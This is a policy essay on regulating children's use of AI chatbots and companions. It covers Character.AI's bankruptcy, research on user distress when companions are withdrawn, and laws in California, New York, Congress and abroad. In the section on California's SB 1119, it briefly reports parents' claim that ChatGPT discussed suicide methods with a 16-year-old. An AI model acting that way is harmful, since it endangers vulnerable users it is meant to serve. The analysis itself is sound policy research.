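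Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy is weak evidence that companion services cannot survive without children, because minors were a small part of the company's users by its own count, and it also faced the lawsuits. It shows how little protection users have when a companion's maker fails. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and adults' data would move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and data would not.

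### What a withdrawal does to users

Do and colleagues tried to measure the harm across many such cases. They found 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended an AI companion. In 15 of these, the company acted for safety or legal reasons or to follow another company's rules, such as an app store's. For 19 of the 30, they collected 7.1 million posts and comments from the services' Reddit forums, covering 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored it for language of grief.

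Their model for each day can be written in simplified form as:

distress = usual level + existing trend + background + jump + (daily change × days since the event)

The last two terms apply only after the change. The background comes from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, where a bad week in the news would also affect posts. The jump is therefore the rise left after accounting for the forum's own trend and the general mood.

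Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped when the change took effect, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. The jumps in suicidal expression, loneliness, stress and depression were larger when a company removed something that users needed to keep the relationship going. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 cases and offered practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight. Users' reactions tended to be worse on several measures when companies offered no such help.

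The study's design probably exaggerates the harm. For most changes short of a shutdown, the researchers included an event only if users had reacted badly to it. Upset people are also more likely to post, which would raise the average even if no individual felt worse than before. Reddit's posters are mostly the keener users, and the classifiers may have read jokes and exaggeration as distress. However, a child in real trouble may stop posting and so not be counted.

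Two weeks is also too short to show whether the distress lasts, which we would need to know to judge how entrenched the habit is. If the distress fades within a month or two, as the habit model would suggest, the harm from a withdrawal is temporary, and notice and support could reduce it. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among the most attached.

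One of the 30 cases involved young children. Moxie was a talking robot for 5- to 10-year-olds, including children with developmental differences. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round collapsed, and researchers who studied the families described emotional distress and practical burdens. The company released software that let some owners keep the robot's basic functions working. Parents had bought Moxie to help with social skills, so they did not want the habit to end.

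### Which habits look entrenched

Using AI for schoolwork looks like the most entrenched habit by late 2026, although few children seem emotionally attached to it. Half of the children who use AI use it for schoolwork every week, many on school devices, and a pupil who stops may fall behind. But only 16% of those who use it for homework say they struggle to start or finish without it, rising to 28% among daily users. The habit would be hard to undo mainly because teachers set work on the assumption that AI exists. How pupils use AI could still change, because a company could make its chatbot give hints instead of answers without asking any pupil to give it up.

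Asking chatbots for advice about health and feelings is not yet an entrenched habit for most children, but it is becoming one. Children's use of chatbots for emotional advice rose by nearly half in a year. Few children would turn to a chatbot before a person about their feelings, so most still have somebody else to ask. Secrecy is the main obstacle to changing the habit, since parents cannot help change a habit they don't know about.

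Using chatbots for companionship is probably an entrenched habit for a small minority of children and a shallow one for the rest. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest. In the 2025 survey, a third of the teenagers who used companions had discussed something serious with one instead of a person. Any rule that ended these conversations abruptly would hurt lonely children most, and they have the strongest reason to look for another chatbot. The habit of using a particular companion app looks weaker, since one company ended it for all its teenage users and did not reverse the decision.

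Children between 9 and 12 have the least settled habits. Only 26% of them used AI in their free time every week, compared with 47% of teenagers, and 14% would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork. But in the March survey, 25% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI showed at least one of three signs of dependence: finding a month without it hard, struggling with homework without it, or feeling that it understood them better than most people do. The figure was 28% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 36% among 16- and 17-year-olds, so most of the increase comes in the later teens.

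## When to set rules for children's use of AI, and which kinds of rule

Children's habits with chatbots are at different stages, so legislators can decide separately when to regulate each one. For each habit, they have to weigh the harm from a mistaken early rule against the harm from a late one. A simple formula shows which facts matter most.

### A rule for deciding when to act

Suppose a government is thinking of restricting a practice, such as chatbots professing love to teenagers, before anyone knows how harmful it is. Let:

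- p be the chance that the practice is harmful
- H be the harm it does while the government waits to find out
- C0 be the cost of changing the practice now
- C1 be the cost of changing it later
- E be the benefit lost if the government restricts the practice and it turns out to be harmless

If the government waits and the practice proves harmful, children suffer H and the government then has to pay C1. Waiting therefore costs p(H + C1) on average. If the government acts now, it pays C0 in any case and has a 1 − p chance of losing E for nothing. It should act now if:

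p(H + C1) > C0 + (1 − p)E

If p = 0.3, H = 10, C0 = 2 and E = 5, acting now costs 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5. If a later change would cost 20, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 20) = 9, so the government should act now. If a later change would cost only 5, waiting costs 0.3 × (10 + 5) = 4.5, so it should wait. In this example, acting early is worthwhile only if delay makes the change more than about four times as expensive.

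The gap between C0 and C1 measures how much more entrenched the practice becomes. Chatbot companies seem to earn little from advertising to minors, so a ban would cost them little today but might cost them much more once they depend on the money. With invented figures of C0 = 0, C1 = 8, H = 2 and E = 1, the formula favours a ban if the chance of harm is above 9%. Pupils and teachers already rely on AI for schoolwork, so a ban there would be nearly as disruptive now as in five years, and a mistaken one would take away something useful. With figures, also invented, of C0 = 10, C1 = 12, H = 10 and E = 20, the chance of harm would have to exceed 71%.

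The formula assumes that an early rule works. If a rule prevented only half of H and C1, it would save 4.5 in the first example instead of 9, which is less than the cost of 5.5. Australia's experience with its minimum age makes this a realistic worry.

It also treats E as a fixed loss, although a mistaken rule keeps doing damage until someone repeals it. COPPA's age of 13 and the 1980 limit on the FTC's power over children's advertising have outlasted several attempts to change them. If an early rule is so hard to undo that E is 10, acting now costs 9, the same as waiting. If a rule is easy to undo and E is only 2, acting now costs 3.4, and the government should act even if a later change would cost only 5. How easily a government can reverse a rule may therefore matter as much as when it adopts the rule.

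Finally, waiting helps only if evidence arrives. Researchers still disagree about the effects of social media after two decades, so a government that waits for proof about chatbots could still be waiting when their use is entrenched. By then it might decide to live with a harmful practice because changing it would be even worse.

### California's first law and its replacement

California's SB 243, which became law in 2025, covers *companion chatbots*, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Every operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Under the text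 the Legislature passed, anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may struggle to tell whether the definition covers general-purpose chatbots.

SB 243 repeated the weakness of COPPA by giving companies duties only towards users they knew were minors. Congress has kept that test for 28 years, but California dropped it in less than one. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the duties that depend on knowing a user is a minor with a much longer list, most of it in force from 1 July 2027. The act is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him.

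According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator can get a user's age from the phone's operating system or app store, under a separate California law, or skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. The phone supplies the age someone entered during setup, so parents who help their children lie could still defeat the age check.

For under-18s, the law sets defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change:

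- The chatbot does not carry information from one conversation to the next, with looser terms for 16- and 17-year-olds if the company has safeguards.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than an hour.
- Total use of one company's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

A child who reaches the limit on ChatGPT can therefore continue on Gemini, much as Korean children moved to mobile games.

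Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. They may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertisements, but they may show advertisements based on the child's age, general location, device and the interests the child expresses in that session. California therefore lets chatbot companies fund children's use with advertising, as American broadcasters did, and changing that later could be expensive.

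The changeover appears to leave a gap. The deletion of SB 243's duties towards minors has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. Unless another law covers those months, companies will not have to give children break reminders during them.

### OpenAI's support and the changes to the bill

In October 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office accused OpenAI of lobbying against child-safety legislation, days after Newsom vetoed her stricter chatbot bill. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed their ballot measure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), the two organizations halted the measure after child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to the decision to bypass the legislature.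 The bill itself built on the measure's framework, and Bauer-Kahan co-authored it.

OpenAI endorsed California's bill at the end of August. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, praised the bill for recognising that "AI is not social media" and for leaving teenagers access to learning tools. OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already had many of the protections the bill would require, so compliance should cost OpenAI less than it costs smaller rivals. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. Companies with yearly revenue below $500 million need not pay for the law's independent audits until 2032.

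The bill changed over the summer. The June version would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours by default, given researchers access to audit data and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report. The final law includes none of these provisions, and it requires audits every two years instead of every year. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) argued that a chatbot's memory of past conversations helps it apply safeguards and support learning. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman had contacted Newsom and that late amendments narrowed when families could sue, but it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments.

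The changes to memory may be reasonable, since a chatbot that forgets a child's earlier distress could give worse help. Losing the public report and the researchers' access is harder to defend, because early rules rest on little evidence and these provisions would have helped outsiders find out whether this rule was working.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also trying to word state laws to exclude some of their key products. An exemption adopted now could outlast the reasons for it, because companies would move their services for children into the exempt products and would then have revenue to defend.

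### New York and other states

New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of California's. Companies must verify users' ages and offer at least one method that does not depend solely on a government ID. For users under 18, they must stop chatbots from pretending to have human emotions, claiming a personal or romantic relationship with the user, or asking emotional questions unprompted. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data.

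The ban on unprompted emotional questions targets the early stage of attachment, before a child relies on the chatbot. But it will be hard to decide which questions to ban, since a teacher's chatbot might reasonably ask a frustrated pupil how she is feeling.

The Georgia General Assembly has also passed a companion chatbot bill, with age verification in certain circumstances and separate terms for chatbots that licensed mental health professionals operate. By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that many of the bills copy social media rules that did not work, such as age verification and blanket bans.

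That criticism is partly right. Such rules may work better for chatbots, where friends have less influence and companies have better evidence of users' ages, but legislators cannot assume they will.

### The GUARD Act and its rivals

The strictest proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal among the first cosponsors. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and punish companies whose chatbots solicit minors for sexual content or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley says the vote came despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

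The GUARD Act has been on the Senate calendar since May, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Mollenkamp reported in November that the defence bill included a measure to help victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms, but she did not mention the GUARD Act. If Congress does not pass the act before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

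The original version of the bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would have required an account to use any chatbot. On the day the law took effect, it would also have frozen every existing account until the owner proved their age. The committee replaced that text when it approved the bill. A freeze would have avoided Australia's difficulty with false ages in old records, and compulsory accounts would have covered children who use chatbots without logging in. But every adult would also have had to prove their age to use a chatbot for any purpose.

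Civil liberties groups say the bill is too broad because it defines a chatbot as almost any system whose answers its developers have not fully scripted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation predicts that companies facing heavy fines "won't parse small distinctions" and will block minors entirely, as quoted in The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. NetChoice told Roll Call that the age checks would create stores of sensitive data that criminals could steal. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) adds that the bill leaves parents no say. Hawley replies that companies could still offer children age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

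COPPA's history supports the civil liberties groups' view of how companies would respond, since many general-audience websites banned under-13s rather than seek parents' consent. Duball gives the GUARD Act's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation, which would give companies even more reason to be cautious.

A bill from Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, is milder. According to The Daily Signal, it would limit chatbots for under-13s without requiring age verification, and give parents family accounts with access to their children's chat logs. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, unanimously approved a package in August that also included family accounts.

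If parents can read chat logs, some young people who now ask chatbots for help in secret may stop, a drawback that time limits do not have. Civil liberties groups had a similar fear about parental consent in 1998.

The bills also differ on state law. The Cruz–Schatz bill would override conflicting state laws, though states could still pass their own protections for children under 13. The GUARD Act would let states keep any law that protects users at least as well. A national override adopted now would be hard to undo, because companies would build one service for the whole country and oppose a return to separate state rules.

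### Rules outside the United States

Other governments have mostly extended general laws to chatbots. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to any product that does this, so it does not depend on a definition of companions, but regulators must show that the harm is significant.

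A 2025 Italian law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. Italy already used that age for consent to data collection, so, like the United States, it borrowed an age limit from an older problem. In Australia, industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 require companion chatbot services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. China's draft rules of December 2025 went beyond content to the relationship itself, and proposed requiring a guardian's consent before a minor uses a chatbot for emotional companionship.

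### Kinds of rule and existing users

| Kind of rule | What happens to existing users | Case in its favour | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access ban | They lose the service | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers and did not have to reverse the decision | Most Australian under-16s kept using the restricted platforms |
| Limit on features | They keep the service but lose part of it | American limits on commercial minutes have lasted since 1992 | South Korea's gaming curfew left out mobile games, and children moved to them |
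| Default settings | They get stricter settings that somebody can change | Most Americans who had a tool for limiting their phone use were still using it 12 weeks later | South Korea's voluntary blocking system had no measurable effect on gaming time |
| Rules for new accounts or birth cohorts | They keep what they have | Sweden banned children's commercials before its own broadcasters sold any | Rules protecting old coal wagons kept them on British railways for decades |
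| Review or expiry dates | It depends on the rule under review | The 1980 freeze on new FTC advertising rules ended on schedule, while the clause on children's advertising, which had no end date, is still in force | The FCC dropped its limits on commercial time in 1984 because it trusted the market |

An *access ban* should be easier to maintain for chatbots than for social media. But a ban on companion apps alone would leave children free to confide in ChatGPT, and a ban on all chatbots would take away homework help. Legislators could make a ban easier on the few children who depend on an AI companion by requiring companies to give notice before cutting off access, refer children to human help and let them save their conversations.

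*Limits on features* work better where companions and general chatbots overlap. A ban on romantic role-play with minors applies equally to Character.AI and ChatGPT, and a regulator can check compliance by posing as a child. Vaguer limits, such as SB 1119's on excessive flattery, will be harder to test. They are also easier to challenge in court than a limit on notifications, because they depend on what a chatbot says. Courts have not yet settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

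*Default settings* do little harm if they are mistaken, because families who object can change them. But they protect children only if someone wants the protection. SB 1119 partly solves this by locking the defaults unless a parent links an account, so children whose parents take no interest keep the stricter settings. Some parents will lift the limits as readily as others helped their children join Facebook.

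*Rules for new accounts or birth cohorts* avoid taking anything away from people who already use a service. A law that barred anyone born in 2016 or later from using companion chatbots would affect children of about 10 and under in 2026. It would not cover every minor until 2034, when the chatbots that legislators had in mind would no longer be in use. A rule for new accounts would work faster, but it would reward children who signed up early, and others could borrow or buy old accounts.

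Rules for new products suit chatbots better. SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Companies replace their models quickly, so a rule for new models would soon reach nearly every user without closing anyone's account.

A rule with an *expiry date* ends unless legislators vote to keep it, whereas a rule under *review* stays in force while somebody examines it. Congress often fails to pass children's bills, so many useful rules would probably lapse if they had expiry dates. But the power to review a rule is not enough. The FCC can review its limits on children's commercials and has left them unchanged. A regulator also needs a deadline and published data, and California's final law has little of either.

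### Matching rules to habits

Legislators have the strongest case for acting now on practices that few companies or children depend on yet. These include advertising in children's chats and chatbots that profess love to minors or claim to be conscious. The chance of harm does not have to be high to justify a rule, because a mistaken rule would deprive children of little, while a late one could meet the kind of opposition American broadcasters put up.

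For children who already confide in a chatbot, changing its features and defaults seems safer than abruptly ending the relationship. A ban on companion chatbots might still be justified if better evidence shows serious harm, but it should come with notice, support and a review date.

Rules about AI for schoolwork need the most caution, because many pupils already use it to learn. Design rules, such as requiring AI to give pupils hints before answers by default, would preserve most of the benefit. Numerical limits in early laws also need to be easy to change. Nobody yet knows whether two hours a day is the right limit, so legislators could let a regulator set it and require the regulator to decide again every two or three years.

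Combining so many measures in one law is risky. The FTC's 1978 plan put every remedy in one proceeding, which helped to unite its opponents. SB 1119 still passed its final Senate vote 39–0, but the largest chatbot company had already adopted many of its measures and may be less willing to support rules that would cost it more.

Comparing states with different laws could also provide evidence that has usually been lacking for children's media. New York's restrictions will begin in January and most of California's in July, while many states still have no comparable law. Researchers could survey children in New York, California and states without such a law before and after each date to see whether the children rely on chatbots less, move to other services or claim to be adults. The surveys would have to begin before January to measure how children in New York behaved without the law.
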